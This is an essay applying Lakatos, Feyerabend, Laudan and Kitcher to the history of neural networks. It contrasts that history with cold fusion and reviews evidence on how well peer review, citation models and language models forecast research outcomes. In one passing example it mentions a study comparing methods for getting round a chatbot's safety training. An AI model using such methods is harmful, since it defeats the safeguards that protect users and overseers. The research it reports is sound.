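From 1986 to 1992 the programme was progressive. Many researchers had thought neural networks were nonsense, so a network that found its own features was an unexpected result. Martin and Pittman's discovery that about 5,000 examples were enough, when theory called for a million, was just as surprising, but it counts less in the programme's favour because no supporter had predicted it. The programme's main problem was its lack of important applications. The DARPA panels blamed weak hardware. Because they also said when better chips would arrive, this explanation was reasonable until that date passed.

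Supporters had much more to explain away between 1993 and 2005. Extra hidden layers seldom helped, recurrent networks could not connect events far apart in a sequence, and TD-Gammon's method did poorly at chess and Go. Supporters could say that computers were too slow and datasets too small. This explanation later proved largely correct, but unless they also said how much computing power and data would be enough, it protected the programme without predicting anything new.

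Neural network researchers handled the trouble with recurrent networks better. In the early 1990s Sepp Hochreiter, and then Bengio and two colleagues, showed that gradients tend to shrink towards zero as they pass back through many steps of a sequence. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published long short-term memory, a network design meant to prevent this. On artificial problems it learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. This is the kind of repair Lakatos wanted, because it came from an analysis of how the networks learn and let them do something they couldn't do before. Long short-term memory's large practical successes, in speech and translation, came many years later.

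After 2006, supporters at first blamed the failures of deep networks on bad starting weights. Hinton's group proposed finding better ones by training each layer separately on unlabelled data. Deep networks prepared this way beat shallow ones, as supporters had expected, but the explanation was mostly wrong. Cireşan and colleagues later trained deep networks without the procedure, and it made little difference in Microsoft's speech experiments. A mistake in the protective belt need not damage the core, and this one was useful because it persuaded people to try deep networks again.

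### How the programme looked in 2000

An observer who applied Lakatos's test at the end of 2000 would probably have judged neural networks to be degenerating. The one clearly confirmed forecast compared a new network with an older one, not with rival methods. Support vector machines had matched neural networks at recognising single digits. In speech recognition, networks mainly supplied features to older systems. Jackel's deadline for a theory had just passed.

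There was limited evidence in favour of neural networks: long short-term memory, some banks' cheque readers, and Ellis and Morgan's finding that speech networks improved as the networks and their training sets grew. It was enough to show that no rival had fully superseded neural networks, which for Lakatos would require a rival to account for all of their successes and predict more. Support vector machines had matched the networks on one task, and they did not learn features.

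Lakatos also has a rule that might have protected neural networks: we should not abandon a young programme that would count as progressive if its strong rival did not exist. Bell Labs' error rate on digits kept falling from one LeNet to the next, so the networks pass this test if they were still young in 2000. They were then 14 years old counting from the *Nature* paper on backpropagation, and more than 40 counting from the perceptron. Lakatos does not say when a programme stops being young, so his rule supports either keeping or abandoning them.

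LeCun thinks the field was wrong to abandon neural networks for over ten years. Ali Rahimi had told a leading machine learning conference that the subject had become a kind of alchemy, because researchers did not understand why their methods worked. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun replied that the same attitude as Rahimi's had led researchers to abandon neural networks "despite ample empirical evidence that they worked very well in many situations". Those researchers preferred methods with proofs, which he compares to looking for lost car keys under a street light. He adds that the telescope came before the theory of optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics.

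Lakatos's account supports LeCun on the need for theory. Bohr's programme made what Lakatos calls breathtakingly fast progress although its foundations contradicted each other, so the lack of a proof that training would succeed was no sign of degeneration. But LeCun also says the field ignored methods that worked better than their rivals, and his own 1998 results on single digits do not show that they did. Researchers also had reasons unrelated to proofs to switch to support vector machines, which were easier to use. LeCun's complaint is stronger for the years after convolutional networks had clearly won on NORB's cluttered photographs. Leaving neural networks in 1998 was reasonable, but by 2007 there was enough evidence to look at them again.

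### Feyerabend's objection and Lakatos's reply

In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standards have no practical force without a time limit. Apparent degeneration may be the start of a long advance, so a scientist can always argue for waiting. If Lakatos sets a limit, the scientist can ask why it shouldn't be a little longer. Feyerabend concluded that the standards were either empty or open to the same criticism Lakatos had made of stricter ones.

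The neural network case supports him. Support vector machines caught up with neural networks on digit recognition in 1998, and deep networks began to do well on a speech benchmark in 2009. A ten-year limit starting in 1998 would have ended support one year too early. A fifteen-year limit would have saved neural networks, but it would also have funded every failing programme of the time for another fifteen years.

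Some programmes need far longer than any limit a funder could sensibly adopt. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weight of every pure element was a whole number. By 1860 Jean Stas had measured enough exceptions to declare the idea baseless. Scientists explained most of the exceptions only in the twentieth century, when they found that many elements are mixtures of atoms with different weights, each close to a whole number.

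Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with telling scientists what to do about it. He held that scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, if they admit its poor record. He also held that both sides' records should be public at all times. By this standard, Hinton and LeCun were not irrational to continue, but LeCun's 2007 slides fell short of it because they left out the support vector machine's best result on digits.

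The reply works for an individual scientist but less well for a funder. Lakatos also says that journals should reject papers from people who stay with a degenerating programme, and that foundations should refuse them money. This makes the score a rule for action again, so Feyerabend can again ask how long the foundation should have waited. Lakatos admits that such decisions need common sense and a right of appeal. A funder can avoid much of the difficulty by reducing support as the score gets worse instead of ending it on a fixed date. A small grant to a programme with a poor score can still be a good investment, since pursuing an idea does not require believing it.

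### Laudan's rate of progress

Larry Laudan's rule doesn't need a time limit. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) summarises the rule as saying that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it has a higher rate of progress than any of its rivals. A research tradition is roughly what Lakatos calls a programme, and its rate of progress is how effectively its theories solve problems over time. A young programme with few results can therefore deserve more effort than an old one with many, if it is improving faster.

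In 1998 this rule would have favoured support vector machines. Over the previous three years they had become much faster at recognising digits, while LeNet-5's best error rate had barely changed. The rule would have favoured neural networks in the late 1980s and again by about 2011, when error rates in speech recognition were dropping sharply.

These recommendations match what most researchers did, though at the end they come perhaps a year earlier. The rule can therefore help someone join a revival early, but it cannot identify a sound programme during a slump. It may also favour programmes whose rapid progress will soon stop. Many of Gracia's fast-growing topics soon stopped growing, though he counted publications, while Laudan measures progress by solved problems.

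Solved problems are also hard to count. *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (1978) notes that Laudan has to count and weigh them. In 1998, a researcher who gave most weight to recognising single digits would have found support vector machines progressing faster, while one who gave more weight to reading whole cheques could have favoured neural networks.

Critics mostly objected to Laudan's separation of progress from truth, which he defends in *Philosophy of Progress* (1978) by arguing that history gives us no reason to believe that scientific theories are true. The separation suits engineering well, because a bank that buys a cheque reader does not mind whether anyone has a true theory of why it works. Von Eckardt, however, criticises the rule itself, with particular attention to whether cognitive science was worth pursuing.

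### From predicting facts to solving tasks

Lakatos wrote about theories that explain nature, while the neural network programme mostly aimed to build machines, so his test needs some changes to fit. In engineering, a prediction is a claim about what score a method will reach on a particular task, by what date, and with how much data and computing power.

Engineering programmes also compete differently from scientific ones. Lakatos held that every new fact one programme predicts is a difficulty for its rival. This is true of two theories of planetary motion, because they cannot both be right, but rival engineering programmes can both build machines that read digits. A prediction therefore favours one engineering programme over another only if it includes the score that the best rival will reach. The forecast that networks would outperform their rivals as databases grew included a comparison,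 but no numbers or date.

A machine that depends on hand-made parts is like a patchwork theory. Bell Labs' first zip code reader used hand-set weights, so its success was poor evidence that networks can learn features. Its successor worked without them, which did support that core idea. If a programme instead needs more hand-made parts for every new task, its successes become weaker and weaker evidence for its core idea.

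Lakatos saw another loophole in his definitions. Someone can attach an unrelated hypothesis to a theory and claim progress if the hypothesis turns out to be true. An engineer can do the same by adding a component that already works. The speech systems of 2012 kept the older hidden Markov model, but researchers could still credit the deep network with the gains where they had replaced only the mixture model.

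### Keeping the record

A funder can apply the adapted test with a written record.

1. State the core idea in one sentence and ask a supporter to agree to it. Otherwise supporters can change the core later and call it a detail.
2. List the predictions in the programme's papers, talks and grant proposals. For each one, note the date, the deadline, the inputs it assumes and the score it expects from the best rival. Leave out any that supporters made after seeing the result.
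3. Mark each prediction as confirmed, missed or open. Put forecasts with no deadline in a separate list, because they can never be missed.
4. List the main changes to the programme over the same period. Count a change as a rescue if supporters made it after a failure and it led to no new prediction.
5. Do the same for the strongest rival.

Suppose two programmes have each made twelve important changes in five years, and seven of the first programme's changes were rescues, compared with three of the second's. This doesn't prove that the first programme is a dead end, but its supporters should be able to explain why it needed more rescues. A programme can improve its count by making safe predictions, so the funder should give most weight to predictions that a rival's supporters would bet against.

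For neural networks between 1993 and 2000, the record would have had one confirmed prediction, one missed and one open. The open prediction mattered most because it was the only one about whether networks would overtake their rivals. A funder unsure whether the programme was degenerating could have paid for a larger database of varied images and tested both methods on it. LeCun's group built a small database of this kind, NORB, a few years later.

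## What a small, loyal research community shows

A few groups kept working on neural networks through the years when the method's record of predictions looked poor. People who tell the story often say outsiders should have taken this persistence as a sign of promise. Able people who stay with an unpopular idea may know something others don't, but they may also stay for reasons unrelated to whether the idea is right.

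### The people who kept neural networks going

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun led the best-known groups. LeCun had been a postdoctoral fellow in Hinton's laboratory, and Bengio had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. LeCun told Mitchell that when he and Hinton met in 1985, they could finish each other's sentences. Because of these ties, their agreement that neural networks were promising counts for less than three independent opinions would. Schmidhuber's group in Lugano worked largely apart from them.

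The Neural Information Processing Systems conference, then called NIPS, began in 1987 as a meeting for people who studied artificial and biological networks. By 2000 other methods had taken it over. Patrice Simard, a former Bell Labs colleague of LeCun's, and two co-authors recalled in 2003 that the organisers had noticed that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. LeCun says the conferences rejected most of his circle's papers because hardly any reviewers wanted to hear about the subject.

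The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a mostly government-funded non-profit, had supported Hinton since 1987. In 2004 he, Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded it to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). About 15 people, including biologists and engineers, came to the meeting where the group asked for funding. Early members of the programme included LeCun, Andrew Ng, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. Hinton led it for ten years, during which CIFAR gave it about $1 million a year. By comparison, DARPA had committed about $23 million a year to neural networks in 1988.

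The programme spent part of its money on recruitment and meetings. In 2005 it held a week-long summer school for 28 students chosen by competition. In 2007 the group proposed an official NIPS workshop on "deep learning", a name it had adopted because people made fun of "neural networks". The organisers refused, so the group held its own workshop with CIFAR's money, and by LeCun's account hundreds of people came. He says that from about then, papers on the subject began to reach reviewers who knew something about it.

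CIFAR renewed the programme in 2008, according to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*. The renewal was weak evidence that experts considered neural networks promising, since Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* reports that CIFAR renews most of its programmes at least once.

### Why people stay

Researchers may stay with an idea because the evidence convinces them, but also because they have spent twenty years learning techniques that are of little use elsewhere, because their reputation depends on the idea, or because nobody else will hire them. A professor with a permanent post can keep going for decades without persuading anyone. All these reasons apply just as well in a programme that is going to fail.

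A shrinking community also loses its doubters first. The people who remain after ten bad years will nearly all believe in the idea, whatever its merits, so their agreement is very weak evidence for it. Even the neural network researchers were less loyal than people usually say, since LeCun spent about five years on document compression.

Funding can produce loyalty. CIFAR encouraged its researchers to share ideas and "stick to their beliefs", according to BloombergQuint's *Apple and Its Rivals Bet Their Futures on These Men's Dreams*. Hinton gives young scientists similar advice in Communications of the ACM. He reasons that if people say your intuitions are wrong, you should follow them anyway, because if they are good you will be right to, and if they are bad it doesn't matter what you do. A scientist in a dead end could follow this advice with equal confidence. What they do would still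 matter to whoever is funding them, and a student with bad intuitions could have joined a better project instead.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons held a press conference at the University of Utah. They had run an electric current through palladium in heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium replaces the ordinary kind. They reported far more heat than chemical reactions could produce, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal. Because nuclei repel one another strongly, conventional fusion experiments heat them to millions of degrees to make them fuse.

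Other laboratories tried at once, and most found neither the heat nor the neutrons that fusion should produce. The Georgia Institute of Technology announced that it had detected neutrons but withdrew the claim three days later because its detectors had been reacting to heat. On 1 May, at a meeting of the American Physical Society, eight of the nine leading speakers said they considered the original claim dead.

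Cold fusion's supporters carried on, mostly under the name "low-energy nuclear reactions". They have their own journals and meetings, and held their 27th international conference in 2026. The historian David Kaiser calls them a "shadow community" in Greshko (2019), *Cold fusion remains elusive—but these scientists may revive the quest*. One of them, the French physicist Jean-Paul Biberian, has kept experimenting long into retirement, according to a sympathetic profile by Ventura (2026), *Jean-Paul Biberian*. If loyalty were strong evidence that a field is promising, cold fusion would have a better case than neural networks, because its supporters have held out for 37 years, while the slump in neural networks lasted about 15.

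Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, called Peter Hagelstein of MIT, a long-time supporter of cold fusion, a "living monument to the sunk-cost fallacy", meaning that Hagelstein persists because of what he has already put into it. The Breakthrough Institute's *How Anomalous Science Breaks Through* objects that Gelman assumes cold fusion is a dead end and offers no technical argument. The objection is fair, because in 2000 someone could have made the same charge against Hinton. But the essay, though sympathetic to cold fusion, concedes that the field has no reference experiment, meaning one that other laboratories can repeat to see the effect clearly.

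### The Google-funded re-examination

Matthew Trevithick, a programme manager at Google, thought scientists had rejected cold fusion too quickly. He had once worked for a company that helped with such research. From 2015 Google spent $10 million on a team of about 30, led by the chemist Curtis Berlinguette of the University of British Columbia. The researchers worked in secret and agreed at the start to publish everything, including failures. Their paper in *Nature*, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), reported no evidence of the effect.

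Physics World's *'Cold case' of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) describes the three main experiments.

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium gives off extra heat once it holds 0.875 deuterium atoms per palladium atom | Several dozen attempts to load palladium that full | Passed the threshold only twice |
| Certain metal powders give off extra heat when heated in hydrogen | 420 samples of nickel powder in purpose-built heat-measuring devices | No extra heat |
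| Firing deuterium into palladium with electrical pulses makes tritium, a by-product of fusion | Runs lasting weeks | No extra tritium |

The 420 samples are strong evidence against the claim about powders, but the palladium experiment hardly tested the original claim, because the team seldom reached the conditions in which supporters expect heat. The researchers therefore wrote, in a passage quoted in Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?*, that scepticism was justified but that nobody could yet rule the phenomenon out entirely. The negative results are more credible because Trevithick had hoped for a different answer.

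Members of the team have since produced fusion in metals, but they did it by firing beams of deuterium at the metal, a method of causing fusion that physicists have known about since 1934. In 2025 Berlinguette's group fired a beam at one side of a palladium foil and used a current to push more deuterium in from the other side. The current raised the number of fusion events by 15%, though the apparatus produced less than a ten-billionth of the energy it used (*Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target*, Physics World, 2025).

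Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, fired much lower-energy beams at palladium and titanium. Theory predicts that fusion drops exponentially as beam energy decreases, but below a certain energy it levelled off. At the lowest energies, the group measured more than $10^{18}$ times as much fusion as theory predicts for bare nuclei. The ratio is that large because the predicted amount is almost zero, and the result still needs confirmation from another laboratory. When the group loaded the metal with deuterium and switched off the beam, the condition closest to the 1989 claim, the detectors registered nothing above background.

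In *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, Ball considers the Google-funded team vindicated by the 2025 result. He is right about the team's decision to look again, because the behaviour of hydrogen in palladium was worth studying whether or not fusion occurred, but the result doesn't vindicate Fleischmann and Pons.

Supporters continue to report heat. Hylenr (2026), an Indian company that hopes to sell such reactors, announced that one of its devices had run hotter than a comparison device at Texas A&M University. Neutron counts over about five days did not differ from background. The company has left precise heat measurements and tests of several independent reactors to the next phase, so it has not yet done the work needed to answer the main objection.

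### What to look for besides loyalty

The most informative feature is whether independent groups can reproduce the results. Outsiders did this early with neural networks. Martin and Pittman, who were not in LeCun's group, trained networks to read digits in 1989, and the record-setting digit networks of 2010 came from Lugano. In speech recognition, students from Toronto took deep networks to several companies, which then measured the gains on their own recordings. A lack of independent reproduction is strong evidence against a programme. After 37 years, cold fusion still has no experiment that outsiders can repeat reliably. Successful reproduction is modest evidence in favour, because it shows only that an effect is real, and support vector machines were just as reproducible as neural networks.

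When able newcomers join a research programme despite the risk to their careers, their choice is evidence of its promise, because they have no past work to defend and could have chosen another subject. The 28 students of 2005 chose a subject whose papers were hard to publish, and remained so for years. In 2011 LeCun and his students submitted a paper to the main computer vision conference on a network that labelled every pixel of a photograph. It was as accurate as any rival and fifty times as fast as the runner-up, but all three reviewers were strongly against the paper. The students were also learning general machine learning skills, however, so they risked less than a young physicist would by taking up cold fusion.

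An observer should count only people who join after an idea has lost its standing, because many physicists rushed into cold fusion in March 1989 and left within months. It also matters whether they chose to join. David Nagel of the US Naval Research Laboratory became involved when a superior sent for him the day after the announcement (Ventura 2026, *Cold Fusion & LENR*). Google's recruits did choose to take part, and some risked their reputations, but they had $10 million in funding and a good deal of ordinary materials science to publish.

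Members of a healthy community also give up sub-projects that fail. LeCun says he, Hinton, Bengio and Ng were all "obsessed" with first training networks on unlabelled data, yet they dropped this step for most purposes once it proved unnecessary. Cold fusion researchers have moved from palladium rods to nickel powders and other materials, but Fleischmann and Pons never withdrew their claims. A Canadian review in 2013 found 25 theories of how the effect might work. Researchers who still have that many explanations after two decades are probably not eliminating the bad ones.

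Finally, a community can compete on tests that outsiders set. Neural network researchers competed on zip codes from the Postal Service, the error limit set by banks, and ImageNet. Such tests also protect a minority from prejudice. LeCun thinks reviewers in 2011 didn't believe that a method they had never heard of could work so well, but a year later nobody could dismiss the ImageNet score in the same way. Cold fusion supporters, by contrast, have mostly measured their own devices, and when Google's team tested their claims with better instruments, the effects did not appear.

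In 2000, an observer could have used these features to distinguish neural networks from cold fusion, which was not difficult, but not from support vector machines. Supporters of support vector machines also reproduced results, attracted good students and competed on the same handwritten digits. A closed community such as Cyc's is a harder comparison than cold fusion, because its product worked to some extent.

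### Why a field should keep a minority

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher set out a good argument for supporting people who work on an unlikely approach, and it doesn't depend on their being right. Each additional researcher on a crowded approach adds less to its chance of success than the one before, so at some point the next researcher is more useful on another approach, even a less promising one.

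Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches, at most one of which can work. The likely approach has an 80% chance of being the right one, and the unlikely approach has 10%. If $n$ people work on the right approach, they succeed with probability $1-e^{-n/20}$. The field's overall chance of success is then

$$0.8\left(1-e^{-n/20}\right)+0.1\left(1-e^{-(100-n)/20}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number on the likely approach.

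| On the likely approach | On the unlikely approach | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 79.5% |
| 90 | 10 | 83.0% |
| 70 | 30 | 85.4% |
| 50 | 50 | 82.6% |

The best division puts about 30 people on an approach that the calculation assumes has a 10% chance of being right. Having 30 people work on it does not raise that chance.

Left to themselves, researchers may not divide up this way. If all 100 work on the likely approach and share the credit equally, each can expect about 0.8% of the credit for solving the problem. The first to leave would have a 0.5% chance of solving it alone, so someone who wanted only credit would stay. Kitcher thought that ambition and other unscientific motives could sometimes spread people out better than a pure concern for truth. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that rewarding only the first discoverer helps produce a sensible division,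 weighted towards the more promising approach. In this example, that reward is not enough to draw anyone to the less likely approach, so the field needs either stubborn people or a funder like CIFAR.

Kevin Zollman reached a similar conclusion from computer simulations. His simulated scientists choose repeatedly between two methods without knowing which works better. Each uses whichever currently looks better, then learns from its own results and those of the colleagues it is connected to. If all the scientists see each other's results, a run of misleading results can make them all drop the better method, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. Groups with fewer connections take longer but more often settle on the better method.

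Zollman's real-world example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in the stomach lining, and most researchers stopped looking for a bacterial cause. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found one in the 1980s. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that fewer connections between researchers help only in hard cases, where the group is small, data are scarce and the two methods are nearly equal.

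Stubbornness had the same effect as poor communication in Zollman's simulations, because scientists with strong initial opinions kept testing an unpopular method for longer. But when he combined strong opinions with few connections, groups often stayed divided long after the evidence should have settled the question. Cold fusion supporters similarly have firm convictions and separate journals and conferences. Hinton's group had firm convictions too, but its members kept submitting papers to the conferences that rejected them.

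The argument for a minority also doesn't settle how large it should be. Two of the Google engineers behind the cold fusion study, Ross Koningstein and David Fork, propose spending 70% of energy research money on core technologies, 20% on cutting-edge work and 10% on high-risk ideas. In the example above, the best number of people to put on the unlikely approach falls from about 30 to 22 if its chance is halved to 5%, and to about six if its chance is 1%.

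## How well experts and models predict research success

How many researchers should work on a minority approach depends on the chance that it is right, so funders need to estimate that chance. They usually ask a panel of experts, and researchers have recently tried language models too. Several studies have compared such forecasts with the later outcomes of grants, papers, topics and single experiments.

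### Review scores at the NIH

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) holds one of the largest records of expert judgements about proposed research. Three reviewers read each application closely, and the full panel then discusses and scores roughly the top half. The NIH converts the average score into a percentile where lower is better, so an application at the 5th percentile is among the best 5% its panel reviewed.

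The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the peer-review percentile scores of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with the grants' later output. They reported in 2015 that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. Better scores were still associated with more output after the economists controlled for applicants' previous records and institutions.

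Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the percentile accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. When a grant with more citations than the median was compared with one with fewer, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

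Fang and colleagues also imagine that the NIH could afford only half of these grants and chose them by score. A grant from the more-cited half would then have a 58% chance of being funded, which leaves 42% for one from the less-cited half, so the likelihood ratio is 58/42, or about 1.4.

Even when scores predict little about individual grants, they can matter to an agency that funds thousands. Each one-point improvement in percentile score was associated with 9.6 more citations on average, so the fitted line puts a grant at percentile 1 about 180 citations ahead of one at percentile 20, while the median grant had about 128 citations. This probably overstates how well reviewers can predict citations, because only grants at percentile 2 or better had significantly more citations than those with worse scores. Citations per paper also roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while competition for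 grants increased, so recent grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. An earlier analysis of the data found that the year of the award did not affect the relationship between scores and citations, but Fang and colleagues could not adjust for it themselves.

### Why both findings can be true

The two results are compatible because a forecast looks weaker when we test it only on cases it rated highly. Statisticians call this range restriction. Height, for instance, is a great advantage in basketball, but it is a much weaker guide to who is best among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall.

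In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) describe psychologist Robert Thorndike's test for choosing trainee pilots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training, but only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores. The correlation fell because these applicants differed too little for the test to separate them, not because the test had become less accurate.

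A standard formula estimates the size of the effect. Let $r$ be the correlation over all cases, and $u$ the spread of scores in the selected group divided by their spread in the whole population. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the correlation in the selected group is

$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}.$$

Percentiles from 0 to 20 have a fifth of the spread of percentiles from 0 to 100, so $u=0.2$. If the true correlation over all applications were 0.4, the formula would give 0.087 for the top 20%, close to the figure of about 0.09 that Fang and colleagues found. We would expect this result if reviewers were moderately good at sorting all applications but nearly useless at ranking the best fifth.

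Nobody can confirm the figure of 0.4, because nobody can observe what rejected projects would have produced with the grant. Lindner and Nakamura looked at 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008. The NIH funded 17.4% of them, and 97% of the funded ones had percentiles of 30 or better. The few exceptions were not typical of applications with similar scores. Between percentiles 35 and 40, staff picked about one application in 32, often after negotiating changes. Such a project may do better than its score suggested because staff chose it well or improved it.

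Lindner and Nakamura conclude that a proper test would require funding projects at random from the entire range of review scores. They worked for the NIH centre that runs the review panels, so they had an interest in defending the panels, but their statistical point is still valid.

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, propose awarding research grants partly by lottery. Reviewers would remove the weak applications, and the agency would draw the winners at random from the rest. They cite an Australian study which concluded that 59% of funded grants could have gone unfunded because of random variation in scoring.

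A lottery would help a neglected programme only if its applications passed the initial review, and reviewers who rejected neural network papers in the early 2000s might have rejected grant applications for that work too. Fang and Casadevall also report that NIH reviewers tend to give better scores to work close to their own expertise, which puts a programme with few researchers at a disadvantage before the draw.

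### Papers and careers

Forecasts of how much attention a paper will receive are moderately accurate over a year. In *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 98,000 recent AI papers and trained programs to predict each paper's citations in its first 12 months. The best program's ranking had a correlation of 0.53 with the true one, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation. A program given only the title and abstract reached 0.46, and one given only the track records of the authors and of the papers they cited reached 0.37, so content was a better predictor than reputation. The best program's predictions were off by 4.3 citations on average, while the average paper received fewer than six.

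Once a paper has been out for a few years, its early citations give some idea of the later total. In 2013 Albert-László Barabási and two co-authors proposed that a paper's citations after $t$ years follow

$$c(t)=m\left(e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}-1\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ set how soon citations arrive and how long they keep coming. Because $m$ is the same for all papers, a paper's final total, $m(e^{\lambda}-1)$, depends only on its appeal, $\lambda$. To forecast a paper's later citations, one fits $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to its early ones. Diana Hicks and two colleagues repeated the exercise and found that the model gave absurd values for about 15% of papers. Overall, it predicted later citation counts less well than the early count alone did.

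The timing of a scientist's best work is much harder to predict. Roberta Sinatra, Barabási and others reported in 2016 that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be any paper in the sequence, from the first to the last. In a career of 60 papers, someone who has published 20 has a two-thirds chance that the best is still to come. Sinatra and colleagues describe the citations of a paper after ten years as

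$$c_{10}=Q\,p,$$

where $Q$ belongs to the scientist and hardly changes over a career, and $p$ is luck, drawn afresh for each paper. A long publication record therefore helps to estimate $Q$, but not when a large $p$ will arrive. Lu Liu and colleagues added in 2018 that a scientist's most-cited papers tend to come close together, in a streak that may begin at any time.

This supports funding people with good records without expecting their next project to be their best. It is less useful for judging programmes, because a scientist with a high $Q$ may write many well-cited papers in a programme that never reaches its goal.

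In 2015, Qing Ke and colleagues searched 22 million papers for cases of long neglect followed by a burst of citations. They found that delayed recognition was a matter of degree, with no clear line between a few famous exceptions and other papers. One extreme case was William Hummers and Richard Offeman's 1958 paper on a method for making graphite oxide. Its citations took off about half a century later, after physicists had isolated graphene and chemists wanted a cheap way to make it. A curve fitted to the paper's first ten years of citations could not have accounted for that development.

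These papers are a small share of all papers with few citations, so an observer who took early neglect as a sign of hidden merit would mostly pick papers that stayed neglected.

### Research topics

Forecasting which topics will grow is harder than forecasting which papers people will cite. Ajith and colleagues divided AI research into 202 topics and tested forecasts of how each topic's share of papers would change from one year to the next. They scored the forecasts by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for always guessing the true average change, and negative for worse forecasts. Their best simple method, based on how well cited a topic's authors were, scored 0.17. Extending each topic's recent trend in a straight line scored 0.15, and did best on pairs of topics, with 0.19.

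The method that ranked topics best used the citations that a topic's papers had already collected. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.61 with the actual changes but an $R^2$ of −2.37, so they were fairly good at showing which topics would gain relative to others but very poor at showing by how much. A funder deciding how much money to give each topic needs both kinds of information.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BackTrend*, tested whether AI systems could find the early research directions behind now-established topics. They started from 25 AI topics in a 2024 report, such as large language models and machine unlearning. For each topic, they looked for directions that were rare at first, grew in the years up to 2023 and grew again in 2024. Two experts checked the candidates, which left 66 "weak signals". The systems received the topic's name and were supposed to use only evidence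 from before 2024.

The best of seven systems had an F1 score of 10.1%. F1 combines the share of a system's guesses that are right with the share of right answers that it finds. A score of 10.1% is better than it sounds because Zhou and colleagues asked for at least ten guesses per list, and 16 of the 30 lists had only one right answer. Ten different guesses on a list with one right answer can score at most 18%. A system that found every right answer once, using ten guesses per list, would average about 33%.

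On a simpler measure, the best system's first ten guesses covered only 18.5% of the signals. Two annotators reviewed 100 of the guesses that had counted as wrong and judged 57% and 49% of them plausible, so some were probably good answers missing from the reference set. But the systems also had help that no real forecaster gets. They were given topics that had become important, which someone in 2019 would have had to find, and some of the models may have been trained on papers from 2024.

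### The objection that citations measure attention

Nearly all the outcomes discussed so far are counts of papers or citations, which measure how much attention work received, not whether it was correct. Lindner and Nakamura make this criticism of citation counts, the usual measure in their own field. Scientists often cite a paper because it helps persuade readers, and they cite striking positive results more than equally relevant negative ones. Some papers with over a thousand citations report effects that other researchers could not reproduce.

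Attention to a topic also attracts more attention. *SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that topics attract 37% more newcomers after winning a prize. The newcomers write papers and cite their predecessors, so the prize seems to have predicted the topic's growth well even if it partly caused it. *SCIIMPACT* also offers a broader set of measures, with 215,928 pairs of papers or related products from 19 fields that differ in citations, prizes, patents, media coverage or downloads. Patents and downloads come closer to showing that someone found the work useful, but they do not show whether a programme is nearing its goal.

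The objection matters most for neglected programmes, which by definition get little attention. In 1995, a perfect forecaster of attention would have predicted the slump in neural networks, but a funder would have been wrong to conclude that the method was poor. Models trained on publication records learn to predict which topics researchers will pursue or ignore, even when researchers are wrong to ignore them.

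### Predicting experiments

A forecast about an experiment avoids this problem because it can be checked against a measured result. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that researchers had compared in the same paper, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training. The forecaster reads descriptions of both methods, without results, and predicts which did better on most of the tests. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search papers from before June 2024. In every pair used to evaluate the model, at least one method was published after that date.

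They also recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, and took a majority vote on each pair.

| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, picked afterwards | 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained system, full test set | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Trained system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

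The experts picked the better method in 22 of 45 pairs, no better than guessing, while the system got 29 right. The experts often chose wrongly when the more mathematical method was the worse one, which recalls LeCun's complaint about colleagues who preferred methods with proofs. But 45 pairs is a small sample, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each, far less than a reviewer should spend on a grant. The evidence on unpublished ideas is weaker still. The system got 21 of 33 right, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

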